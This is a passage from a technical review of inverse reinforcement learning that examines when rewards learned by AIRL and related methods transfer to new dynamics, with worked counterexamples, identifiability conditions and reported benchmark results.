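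This equation must hold for every action available in s. Neither the left side nor Φ(s) depends on the action, so the average potential of the next state must be the same for every action. If each action has only one possible next state, the average is that state's potential, so all successors of s must have the same potential.

Suppose that one square leads to u or v, and another leads to v or w. The first square forces Φ(u) = Φ(v) and the second forces Φ(v) = Φ(w), so all three are equal. Under the decomposability condition such chains connect every state, so Φ is some constant c everywhere and

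r'(s) = r(s) + (γ − 1)c

With γ = 0.9 and c = 10, the learned reward is 1 lower than the true one in every state. This constant difference does not affect the agent's preferences if episodes have a fixed length, but it can if episodes can end early, as with the mostly negative rewards in the Minatar games.

Gleave and Toyer's version of the proof makes clear that it requires deterministic dynamics. With random dynamics, only the averages have to agree. In an extreme case, every action leads to each state with equal probability. All states are then linked under Fu and colleagues' definition, but the actions make no difference, so the noisy expert acts at random whatever the state-only reward is, and the demonstrations contain no information about that reward. Fu and colleagues do not list deterministic dynamics among the assumptions of this theorem, but they assume them in a separate result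 about AIRL. Under that result, if f reaches its ideal end point, g equals the true reward and h equals the soft value function, each up to a constant. Gleave and Toyer add that AIRL's training is not guaranteed to reach that end point.

The second theorem states the converse, that a reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must be state-only. This is too strong as written, because it covers rewards that depend on the next state. Potential shaping that uses the actual next state leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, and Gleave and Toyer prove that it leaves the behavior of noisy agents unchanged too. The theorem does hold for rewards of the form r(s, a). If actions have no effect, an agent with a state-only reward picks them at random, while a reward that varies with the action would make it prefer some of them.

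Other methods rely on the same two theorems. *f-IRL* (2020), which learns a state-only reward by matching the states the expert visits, restates both to argue that its rewards are disentangled, so any gap in the condition affects it too.

### Moved walls and disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tested the idea in their random environments with 16 states and four actions. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant. When they drew new transitions, a policy optimized for this reward did as well as one optimized for the true reward, whereas a policy optimized for the state-action reward had done only marginally better than random.

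If the transitions are random, counting equations explains this success, though the theorems do not. In each of the 16 states, the average potential must be the same for all four actions, which gives three equations per state and 48 in total. There are only 16 unknown potentials, so with randomly drawn transition probabilities, almost certainly only constant potentials satisfy every equation.

The two continuous tasks were harder. In one, a point had to reach a target in a maze after the wall moved. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant had to run forward after Fu and colleagues disabled and shrunk two of its legs. They learned each reward in the original environment, then used it to train a new policy in the altered one. The table gives their average scores over five runs.

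| What they reused | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On the ant, it led the robot to move in a new way, turning to face its direction of travel and crawling on its hind legs. Agents trained with the other learned rewards did not move forward. The two GAN-GCL rows show that restricting the reward's input to the state is not enough by itself. GAN-GCL had already failed to learn most of the original tasks, so it had little to transfer.

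Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran similar tests with five runs each. In their altered maze, policies trained on the state-only reward scored −8.07 and those trained on the state-action reward scored −19.28, compared with −4.98 for policies trained on the true reward. On their crippled ant, the scores were 175.5, 46.1 and 432.7, in the same order. The state-only reward reached 41% of the true reward's score on the ant in both papers, so its advantage over the state-action reward and its shortfall against the true reward both look real.

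These results support the ambiguity explanation, since Fu and colleagues changed only the input to the reward. They are weaker evidence about memorization, because g was linear in the continuous tasks and Szot and colleagues' state-only networks still overfitted.

### A grid coloured like a chessboard

Gleave and Toyer illustrate how the decomposability condition can fail, using a grid in which every action moves the agent to an adjacent square. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, each move takes the agent to a square of the other colour. The links therefore connect only squares of the same colour, and the proof allows one potential for white squares and another for black.

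Let Φ be 1 on white squares and 0 on black squares, with γ = 0.9. The change in reward, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), is then

white: 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1

black: 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9

The change depends only on the colour of the current square, so a state-only network can represent it. As with any potential shaping, the changes cancel along the way, leaving a total of −1 for every route from a white square and 0 for every route from a black one. The best behaviour therefore does not change, even if the pattern is a thousand times larger.

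Cao and colleagues use a more general version of this construction for environments that move through groups of states in a fixed cycle. Adding c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ from the rewards in the next does not change behaviour. On the chessboard, c is 0.9 and c/γ is 1.

The pattern does harm if the agent can stay put in the target environment. Suppose the true reward is 1 on a white target square and 0 elsewhere. Ignoring noise, the agent should go to the target and stay there, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 once it arrives. The learned reward is 1 − 1 = 0 on the target, −1 on the other white squares and 0.9 on every black square. Under this reward, the agent does best by staying on a black square, which is worth 9, and has no reason to enter the target.

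The agent does better if the target is black, because the target's learned reward is then 1.9 and staying there is worth 19. An agent six steps away, also on black, gets 0.9⁶ × 19 = 10.1 by going to the target, so it goes there. From eight steps away it would get only 8.2, so it stays where it is.

Adding an option to stay put in the source environment removes the ambiguity, because each square then has both itself and its neighbours as successors, which links the two colours. Walls can have the same effect if stepping into one leaves the agent in place. Even one square beside such a wall links white to black.

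But finite demonstrations may provide only weak evidence on this question, because the evidence is then how often the expert bumps into walls. If the expert does so once in 1,000 chances, the pattern above would raise the rate to about 2.5 in 1,000 on black squares, and detecting the difference would take thousands of recorded visits.

Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition. Gleave and Toyer were unable to determine whether standard benchmarks do, including the MuJoCo simulator's robots and Atari games. A point with momentum shows why this is hard to take for granted. In the simplest simulated physics, an action a changes the velocity v but not yet the position x:

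x' = x + v

v' = v + a

All successors of a state have the same position, so no link connects states with different positions. Shaping the reward with any function Φ(x) of the position therefore adds γΦ(x + v) − Φ(x), which depends only on the current state. With Φ(x) = x and γ = 0.9, this term is 0.9v − 0.1x, which gives a bonus for moving right and a penalty for being on the right that exactly offsets it. On a treadmill that cancels the movement, an agent could collect the bonus without the penalty. Simulated legged robots have more complicated dynamics, which may create the missing links, so the example does not show that the condition fails for the ant.

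### A proposed replacement for the condition

Because the decomposability condition is hard to check, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different one. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that the expert moves from one state to another in one step, averaged over the expert's actions. With n states and the identity matrix I, their condition is

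rank(P − I) = n − 1

The rank of P − I is the number of its linearly independent rows. It can't be n, because each row of P sums to 1, so P − I maps every constant vector to zero. The condition requires that P − I map only constant vectors to zero. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou claim that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a state-only reward to be correct up to a constant.

A chessboard with only four squares contradicts the claim. Number the squares clockwise, so that 1 and 3 are white, and suppose that the true reward is zero everywhere, so that the noisy expert moves to each of the two neighbours half the time. Then P − I is

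| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | −1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| **2** | ½ | −1 | ½ | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | ½ | −1 | ½ |
| **4** | ½ | 0 | ½ | −1 |

This matrix has rank 3, so the condition holds. Yet a reward of −1 on white and 0.9 on black produces exactly the same behaviour as no reward. Larger chessboards have the same problem, since the condition holds whenever a noisy expert can reach every state from every other.

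The proof begins like Fu and colleagues' proof. Write b(s) for the difference between the learned and the true reward, and f(s) for the potential (not AIRL's f). For every action,

b(s) = γE[f(s') | s, a] − f(s)

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou then average this equation over the expert's actions, which gives (γP − I)f = b. The original equation no longer has to hold for each action separately, the requirement that had forced all successors to share one potential.

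The proof next replaces b with zero and solves (γP − I)f = 0. It notes that the solutions approach constant vectors as γ approaches 1, and concludes that f is constant. But b is the unknown difference between the rewards, which the theorem is supposed to show is constant. On the four squares, f = (1, 0, 1, 0) and b = (−1, 0.9, −1, 0.9) solve the original equation, and neither vector is constant. As γ approaches 1, b approaches (−1, 1, −1, 1), which is still not constant. For any γ below 1, the matrix γP − I is invertible, so the averaged equation has a solution f for every b and doesn't rule out any reward.

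The rank condition is not necessary either. Suppose that an agent in S can stay there or move to X or Y, where it remains forever. The rows of P − I for X and Y are then zero, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2. But transitions are deterministic and S, X and Y are all successors of S, so Fu and colleagues' theorem still determines the reward up to a constant. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that AIRL cannot recover a disentangled reward in environments that satisfy decomposability but fail the same rank condition. This three-state environment satisfies decomposability and fails the rank condition, but its reward is recoverable.

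A state-only reward is unique up to a constant exactly when every non-constant potential has an expected next value that depends on the action in at least one state. This condition applies to both random and deterministic dynamics. Cao and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for action-independent rewards that generalizes Fu and colleagues' result.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also asked how often their rank condition holds when P is unknown. They modelled each row of P as a random draw from all probability distributions over the states. As the number of states n grows, P − I has one singular value of exactly 0, and the others come within roughly n^(−1/4) of 1. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with this. In this model any state can lead to any other in one step, whereas a square in a maze has at most a few successors. They extend the analysis to known obstacles,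 but only when these affect a limited part of the matrix. The chessboard also satisfies the condition, so the reward may not usually transfer even if the condition usually holds.

### Changing the learning algorithm

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou's theorem does not support their conclusion that poor transfer must come from the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than from AIRL itself. Their experiments do give some independent evidence that the algorithm matters.

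They compared two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is on-policy, so it learns only from the current policy's behaviour. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy and also reuses records of earlier policies, so it needs less new experience. Either algorithm can train the policy alongside AIRL's reward in the source environment, and either can train the new policy in the target environment, which makes four combinations.

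There were five transfer tasks, with five runs for each method:

- Two started from a maze with the opening on the right. The target was either a maze with the opening on the left or a more complicated maze with several barriers.
- One started from a maze with two barriers and ended in the same complicated maze.
- Two started from the normal ant and ended with either disabled legs or legs of twice the length.

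Using PPO in the source environment and SAC in the target did best on all five tasks and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. Using PPO in both worked well in the simplest maze transfer but fell behind on the other tasks. Both versions that used SAC in the source environment did poorly, even the one that also used SAC in the target.

The difference between the first two combinations suggests that transfer sometimes appears to fail because the algorithm did not optimize a usable reward well. Someone who tried only PPO in the complicated maze could have wrongly blamed the reward. The poor results with SAC in the source environment point to the training loop. The demonstrations and the form of the discriminator were the same, but the quality of the saved reward depended on how the policy learned.

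Their explanation for the second result is less convincing. They calculate that off-policy updates have higher variance because these updates weight each action by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data. SAC does not usually use these weights, so something else may have gone wrong. As they describe it, the procedure also passes the discriminator's full reward, f − log π, to the target environment instead of g alone. The shaping term in f is safe there and may have helped the new policy learn, so the scores do not measure the quality of g by itself.

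### Tasks in which actions have costs

Qureshi and colleagues object that many true rewards depend on more than the state. Rewards for walking and running robots usually penalize large motor forces, which are dangerous in many practical applications. A reward that depends only on the state cannot include this penalty.

Suppose a gentle push and a violent push lead to the same next state, but the reward for the violent one is 2 lower. The noisy expert then chooses the gentle push e²/(e² + 1) = 88% of the time. Under any state-only reward the two pushes have equal value, so the model predicts 50% however long it is trained.

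The error can be worse when different actions lead to different places. If an expert avoids a hill because climbing it takes effort, a state-only reward can fit this behavior only by assigning the hill a low value. A robot with a stronger motor would then avoid the hill for no reason. So a state-only reward can still partly reflect the dynamics it was learned under if the true reward depends on more than the state.

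Qureshi and colleagues attribute the shortfall on the crippled ant to the missing force penalty. They report that the ant trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. This fits their explanation, but imperfect training of the reward or the new policy could also lower the score. Training an ant on the true reward without its force penalty would help separate these causes.

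Their own method lets the reward depend on the action and restricts the shaping term instead. It replaces AIRL's free function h with the agent's empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's actions can influence the next state. It also adds empowerment to the policy's objective. On the crippled ant, an agent trained with the resulting reward scored 348.4, about twice the score with AIRL's state-only reward and 81% of the score with the true reward.

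This is a counterexample to the idea that only state-only rewards can transfer in practice, but it comes without a guarantee. If f reached AIRL's ideal end point, using empowerment as the shaping term would set each free number v(s) to the empowerment of state s. The learned reward would then be correct only if empowerment matched the true soft value up to a constant. Empowerment measures an agent's influence over its surroundings, which may have little to do with its task.

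### The loss on ordinary imitation

Restricting the reward to the state can also reduce performance when the environment stays the same. Fu and colleagues gave both versions of AIRL 50 demonstrations for each of four control tasks, and Qureshi and colleagues gave them 20. The two papers used different experts, so scores can be compared only within each paper.

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
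|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, state-action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| Fu and colleagues, state-only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Qureshi and colleagues, state-action | −118.1 | 645.9 | 49.5 | 1,826.3 |
| Qureshi and colleagues, state-only | −134.8 | 271.3 | 33.2 | 121.1 |

The state-only version scored lower than the state-action version in every comparison. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the drop was small on three tasks, but the score fell by half on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Qureshi and colleagues found a larger drop on Half-Cheetah, to 7% of the state-action score.

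Action costs would explain at least part of this. If the true reward depends on the action, g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) generally can't equal the expert's log-probabilities, so the discriminator never reaches its ideal form and the policy trains on a reward that leaves out something the expert cared about. Random dynamics cause a similar problem. Gleave and Toyer note that two actions can lead to the same next state with different probabilities, and so have different advantages. A function of the two states alone can't represent both advantages.

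An engineer who knows the penalty for each action can avoid much of the trouble by adding it to g as a fixed term. The difference between two candidate rewards then still depends only on the state, so the proof about shared potentials still holds. The engineer needs to know the size of the penalty relative to the expert's noise, because doubling all rewards makes the modelled expert less random.

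A state-only reward could depend on the previous action if the state included it. In the swapped-actions example, though, the demonstrations would then contain only "X after a" and "Y after b", so the network would have no data for "Y after a" and "X after b", which the agent would encounter after the swap.

Cao and colleagues show that a deadline can help identify action costs in a single environment. Their expert acts for a fixed number of steps, with a running reward that does not change over time and a final reward that the observer knows. Only the final reward remains after the last decision, so the observer can infer from the expert's choices at that step how the immediate rewards of the actions differ within each state. The observer can then use earlier decisions to infer how the states differ.

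When every action has only one possible outcome, the reward is unique up to a constant if the agent can stay put in the starting state, can reach every state within d steps, and has at least d + 1 steps. The observer needs many recorded runs, because the expert's policy changes as the deadline approaches. On the chessboard grid, the reward is still not unique if the agent cannot stay put, because the alternating pattern does not affect behaviour, with or without a deadline.

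## Whether demonstrations from several environments settle the reward

A state-only reward can transfer, but only if the true reward doesn't depend on the action. Demonstrations of the same task under different dynamics avoid that restriction. A change to the reward that doesn't affect the expert's behaviour in one environment may affect it in another, so only changes that don't affect it in any of the environments remain undetectable.

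### Recovering the reward in the swapped-actions example

Suppose the expert in the swapped-actions example gives demonstrations both before and after the swap. Let d be how much more reward action a earns than action b, and x how much more reward X earns than Y. Before the swap, a leads to X, so the log-odds of choosing a over b are d + 0.9x. The expert chooses a 71% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.9. After the swap, a leads to Y and the expert chooses it only 29% of the time. Together, the two observations give

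d + 0.9x = 0.9

d − 0.9x = −0.9

The only solution is d = 0 and x = 1, which is the true reward. The reward log π, with d = 0.9 and x = 0, satisfies the first equation but not the second. The demonstrations still don't determine a constant added to both actions in S, or one added to both X and Y, but these constants are harmless because every episode passes through S and then X or Y.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. In each environment, the reward equals log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')] for some unknown function v. Since the true reward is the same in both, the two expressions must be equal, which gives

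log π₁(a | s) − log π₂(a | s) = v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')] − v₁(s) + γ₁E₁[v₁(s')]

The observer knows the left side and the dynamics, so these are linear equations for v₁ and v₂. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations and 2n unknowns. Adding a constant to v₁ and a matching constant to v₂ always preserves the equations. If no other change does, the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing", and either the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant or no reward fits both experts. With more than two actions, there are more equations than unknowns, so if the experts had different goals, usually no single reward would fit both. The observer can therefore test the assumption that they share a reward.

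In 2022, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turned this definition into a test that a computer can run. The test uses one matrix per environment, with a row for every state and action and a column for every state, whose columns span the undetectable changes v(s) − γE[v(s')]. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if their two matrices, placed side by side, have rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. At that rank, adding a constant is the only change that is undetectable in both environments. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. Two versions of a 100-square grid also passed, although they differed only in how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring square (20% or 40% of the time).

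Changing only the discount factor can also be enough, but the environment must then meet the same requirement as for learning a state-only reward from a single environment. The chessboard grid does not meet this requirement. The pattern of −1 on white and 0.9 on black is potential shaping for γ = 0.9 and also for γ = 0.5, where Φ is about 0.73 on white squares and −0.53 on black ones. Adding the pattern to the reward therefore does not change the behaviour of an expert who discounts more heavily.

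### Rewards for things the agent cannot influence

Demonstrations from any number of environments cannot determine the reward if part of the state changes independently of the agent, as the weather does. The 2022 paper proves this for any such exogenous variable, even one that evolves differently in each environment. A reward for rain adds the same expected total to every policy in a given environment, so an expert who loves rain and one who hates it behave identically. The colour of the current square on the chessboard is also exogenous, because it alternates whatever the agent does. Moving the walls between demonstrations would not reveal the pattern, as long as every move still changes the colour.

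The missing information does no harm if the agent can't influence the weather in the target environment either. The paper gives a second rank condition for this case, which tests whether demonstrations from the target would narrow down the reward further. If they would not, every reward that fits the source experts also trains an optimal policy in the target.

Two experiments show that a learned reward can work in a new environment even when the demonstrations do not fully identify it. In a grid with random wind, the state included the wind direction, so the reward was never fully identifiable. Four experts with different wind distributions were still enough to train an optimal agent for a new distribution, and adding more experts did not help. The second experiment used an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Two experts gave a rank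 of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but rewards that fitted both experts still transferred to a third environment with much larger fluctuations. Under the added assumption that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, two experts were enough to identify it exactly.

### Environments that differ too little

These conditions assume that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the observer can't distinguish a reward that fits from one that almost fits. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank test can then be badly misleading.

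One example has two states, two actions and a true reward of 1 in state 1. In the first environment, the agent moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The pair passes the rank test for any β above zero. But with β = 0.01, the expert chooses that action about 49.8% of the time, and an expert with the opposite reward, −1 in state 1, would choose it about 50.2% of the time. Telling the two experts apart takes roughly 50,000 recorded visits to state 0.

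Someone with fewer recordings could easily infer the opposite reward. Suppose that in a new environment the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1, and always returns there one step after leaving. The noisy agent leaves 34% of the time under the true reward and 64% under the opposite reward. Without noise, it would leave at every opportunity under the opposite reward.

Cao and colleagues had already noted that their equations need to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies don't become large errors in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour express this requirement geometrically. The reward changes that are undetectable in one environment form a subspace, like a plane through the origin. In ordinary space, two different planes through the origin meet in a line, at an angle anywhere from almost 0° to 90°. Principal angles generalize this to more dimensions.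 The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used in their own subspace.

The first principal angle between two environments is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is undetectable in both. The informative angle is therefore the second, θ₂, which is zero if the environments share another undetectable change. The rank test only checks whether θ₂ is above zero. In the two-state example, θ₂ shrinks in proportion to β.

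Suppose that both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. In any new environment with the same states and actions, a policy trained on that reward then loses at most

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

of the true value, including the entropy bonus. The constants η and σ describe how strongly behaviour responds to changes in the reward. To see where the sine comes from, picture two strips of equal width that cross. Each expert's demonstrations confine the reward to one strip, and the true reward lies somewhere in the overlap. If the strips cross at right angles, the overlap is a small square. If they are nearly parallel, it is a long, thin diamond, and the learned reward can be far from the true one. Compared with an angle of 90°, the bound is about 66 times looser at 10° and more than 6,500 times looser at 1°.

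An engineer can use the bound to choose which environments to pair, but its constants are too large for working out how many demonstrations to collect. For the usual entropy bonus, they include the factors |A|^(2+H) and exp(2RH/τ), where |A| is the number of actions, H = 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest reward and τ is the temperature. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and R = τ = 1, the product of these two factors is about 2 trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and reflect the worst case.

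They tested the prediction in a windy grid, with one expert facing a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. Stronger wind increased the angle θ₂. With between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert, larger angles were associated with more accurate rewards and better transfer, both to a south wind and to a windless grid with relabelled actions.

They also have a result for a single source environment. The loss in the target is then at most

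(2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max) }

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between source and target, and D is the largest distance between any two rewards that the learner may choose from. A reward learned in one environment should therefore work in sufficiently similar ones. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's worst-case result, because their proof lets the potential grow without limit and a finite D does not. For a reward network, limiting the size of the output is easy, but a small limit also has to leave room for the true reward.

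### Choosing where the expert demonstrates next

Usually, an engineer has a fixed list of possible environments, such as different friction settings in a laboratory, and changing the setting costs less than paying an operator for another demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose the next environment from the list.

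They assume that the reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(s, a) of known features. Let V_P(θ) be the noisy expert's expected total, including the entropy bonus, under dynamics P. Its gradient is the total of each feature that the expert expects to collect, by the same argument that gave the likelihood gradient. Its second derivative, the matrix

F_P(θ) = ∇²V_P(θ)

measures how much those totals shift when the reward changes. For a change u in the weights, uᵀF_P u is zero if the change leaves behaviour under P unaffected, and large if behaviour responds strongly. Villin and colleagues use this matrix as their measure of the information that P provides.

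After k rounds, F_k is the sum of these matrices over the environments used so far. The information gain from another demonstration under P is

g_k(P) = max over u of (uᵀF_P u) / (uᵀF_k u)

where u ranges over changes that at least one environment on the list can reveal. The gain is high if P reveals something that the earlier demonstrations barely covered. The learner picks the environment with the highest gain.

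In the swapped-actions example, suppose nine demonstrations come from the original environment and one from the swapped one. A demonstration from either environment gives the same amount of information, but about a different combination of d and x. The gain is 1/9 for the original environment and 1 for the swapped one, so the expert should give the next demonstration in the swapped environment.

The matrices depend on the true θ, which the learner doesn't know, so Villin and colleagues begin with a warm-up in which the expert demonstrates in each environment in turn. Once the estimate of θ is close enough, the learner calculates the gains from it. The gain also limits the loss, because an error in the reward causes loss in P only if behaviour in P is sensitive to that error. After the warm-up, the loss in any environment on the list is at most g_k(P) times the squared radius of the confidence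 region around the estimate.

For an arbitrary target P, after n rounds of m demonstrations each, they prove that the loss is

Õ( d* d_U / (nm) ) + O( g_⊥(P) B² )

with high probability, where Õ leaves out logarithmic factors. The first part comes from having too few demonstrations. Here d_U is the number of independent reward changes that the listed environments can reveal, and d* is a related quantity that also accounts for random variation between demonstrations. This part falls in proportion to the total number of demonstrations, a rate that *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had established for fixed dynamics. The second part comes from what the list cannot reveal. g_⊥(P) measures how strongly behaviour in the target depends on reward changes that are undetectable in every listed environment, and B limits the size of the weights. More demonstrations don't reduce this part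 at all, so the engineer would have to add a different environment.

The first part doesn't depend on the number of environments on the list, but the warm-up does. If only one environment is informative, the guarantee for taking turns is worse by a factor that grows with the length of the list. The theorem also requires m to stay below a limit and the warm-up to use at most half the rounds. How long the warm-up must be depends on unknown quantities, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the budget for the warm-up in their experiments.

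### A test on 1,000 unseen environments

The main test used lists of ten small random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. In the uniformly diverse lists, rewards transferred about equally badly between every pair of environments. In the arbitrarily diverse lists, some pairs were much more alike than others. The learner received one demonstration per round for 100 rounds. Villin and colleagues then trained a new policy for each of 1,000 unseen environments and recorded the largest loss. The table gives this worst-case loss multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs.

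| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Taking turns | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One fixed environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| RIME | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

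The environment-design method picks the environment in which the current reward estimate should do worst. RIME trains one policy to imitate experts from several environments. Behavioural cloning and RIME reuse their policies unchanged, while the other methods train a new policy on the learned reward.

In the uniformly diverse lists, almost all the benefit came from using several environments, and how the learner chose them hardly mattered. In the arbitrarily diverse lists, the learner's choice of environments cut the loss by about a third compared with taking turns. The version without a warm-up scored 12.6, but the theorem covers only the version with one, which scored 13.6. The warm-up was therefore probably longer than necessary.

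Behavioural cloning beat inverse reinforcement learning from one environment on both kinds of list. The copied policy held up better when the dynamics changed, which undercuts the usual argument for learning a reward. The reward learner solved every reinforcement learning problem exactly and assumed the correct model of the expert, so ambiguity about the reward was enough on its own to remove the expected advantage. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, even inverse reinforcement learning that took turns in ten environments did only slightly better than behavioural cloning.

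A second experiment used lists of 100 random mazes with 49 squares and three possible goals. Without a warm-up, active choice did as well across the listed mazes with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In such a maze the expert wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the remaining squares. A demonstration can therefore help the learner infer the reward even when the expert cannot reach a goal.

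All this evidence comes from small environments with finitely many states, and from rewards that are linear in known features. Villin and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, but suggest treating a network's last hidden layer as the features and calculating information only for the final layer's weights. Those features would change during training, so the theorem would not apply as it stands.

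The equations for v₁ and v₂ assume that the reward function receives the same input for a given state in both environments. This holds in the small environments but may fail when a network learns a reward from images. A camera image of a maze shows where the wall is, so a large network could distinguish the two mazes and learn a separate reward for each. Each reward would then be as undetermined as one learned from a single environment. Smoothness might link the two rewards, but the identification theorems don't guarantee it.

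### How errors in the source reward reach the target

Even when the reward is identified, its estimate contains errors, and these carry over to the target policy. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how this happens when the learner has only recorded data from the source and target environments. The source data come from the expert. The target data show what happens after each action but contain no rewards, and the behaviour in them need not be good.

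The obvious procedure has two separate stages. The learner first estimates the reward from the source data, using an anchor to fix the free numbers, and then treats that estimate as known when solving for the target policy. In the first stage, the estimated source dynamics may be inaccurate, or the fitted function may not fully solve its own equation, which leaves a residual. Either error passes directly into the target reward.

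Hao and colleagues instead solve the source and target equations together. With unlimited data this gives the same answer as solving them separately, but with finite data it cancels the residual's effect to first order. For a one-number example that leaves out the anchor's adjustment, suppose the source equation is q = 0.2 + 0.9q, whose solution is 2, and the fit stops at 1.8. The separate procedure carries 1.8 into the target equation. The residual is 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.8 − 1.8 = 0.02, and dividing it by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.2, the difference between the fit and the solution. Solving the equations together in effect adds this correction.

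The correction can't fix errors in the equation itself. If inaccurate dynamics changed 0.2 to 0.19, both procedures would target 1.9. Joint estimation is also a larger problem with its own sampling error, so Hao and colleagues don't claim that it performs better on every dataset.

They tested both procedures on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The target had altered clinical dynamics and a different discount factor and temperature. The table shows results with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, averaged over ten datasets with ten training runs each.

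| Target temperature | Policy loss, separate | Policy loss, joint | Squared value error, separate | Squared value error, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 72.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 22.6 | 2.9 |

Joint estimation cut the error in the predicted value of each state by 87–92%, but the policy's loss fell by only 1–4%. A policy depends on how actions compare within a state, so an error that shifts the values of all the actions by a similar amount barely affects it. The improvement therefore matters mostly for predicting how well a treatment policy will work, and much less for finding the policy.

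Squared reward error was a poor guide to the quality of the resulting policy. At a temperature of 0.05, a variant that started from the separate solution and learned a joint correction had a squared reward error of 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the separate procedure, but both had a policy loss of 0.168.

Joint estimation doesn't address the ambiguity in the reward. Hao and colleagues used "no treatment" as the anchor and treated the resulting reward as the one to transfer. If the reward assumed for an anchor is wrong, solving the equations together only gives a better estimate of the wrong reward.

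### Averaging over the rewards that fit

Often there is only one environment and no trustworthy anchor. For a learner that has only the demonstrations, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose minimizing the average loss over all the rewards that fit them. Picking any one of these rewards is optimistic, while preparing for the worst of them can be too cautious and hard to compute.

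A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy with the lowest average loss over the set of consistent rewards is optimal for the average reward in that set. The learner only needs that average, the set's centroid.

That set is unbounded, so it has no centre until someone limits it. A common choice is to require every reward to lie between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that this favours some expert policies over others before any data arrive. They limit the values and advantages instead, which treats all the policies in question equally. For a noisy expert, the limits allow each free number v(s) to be positive or negative to the same extent. The v terms therefore average to zero, and the centre is

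r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Unrestricted AIRL learns this same reward, and Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu and colleagues had shown it can fail in new environments. They argue that Fu and colleagues did better by adding assumptions, and that log π minimizes the average error when no such assumptions are available.

The defence is sound, but the average depends on how the method represents having no prior knowledge. For every reward that values X more than Y, the set contains a mirror image that values Y more than X and makes up for it with a bonus on action a. Most engineers who train a robot to reach a target know more than the method assumes. Someone who thinks that tasks are usually about where the agent ends up would give those mirror images little weight, which would move the average toward the true reward.

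Lazzati and Metelli illustrated this consequence with simulations on a grid of 100 squares. They reversed the arrow actions in the target, so that the action for moving right moved the agent left. Agents trained on the central rewards still tried to repeat the expert's actions in the squares the expert had visited.

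## Whether regularization repairs the reward or only the policy

Restricting the reward's input and adding environments both shrink the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. Regularization instead makes some reward functions, usually steep or complicated ones, harder for the network to learn, without changing the input or the data. This may give the policy trained alongside the reward a better signal, so that it imitates the expert more closely, or it may make the reward itself more useful for training other policies. Most studies measure only the first effect.

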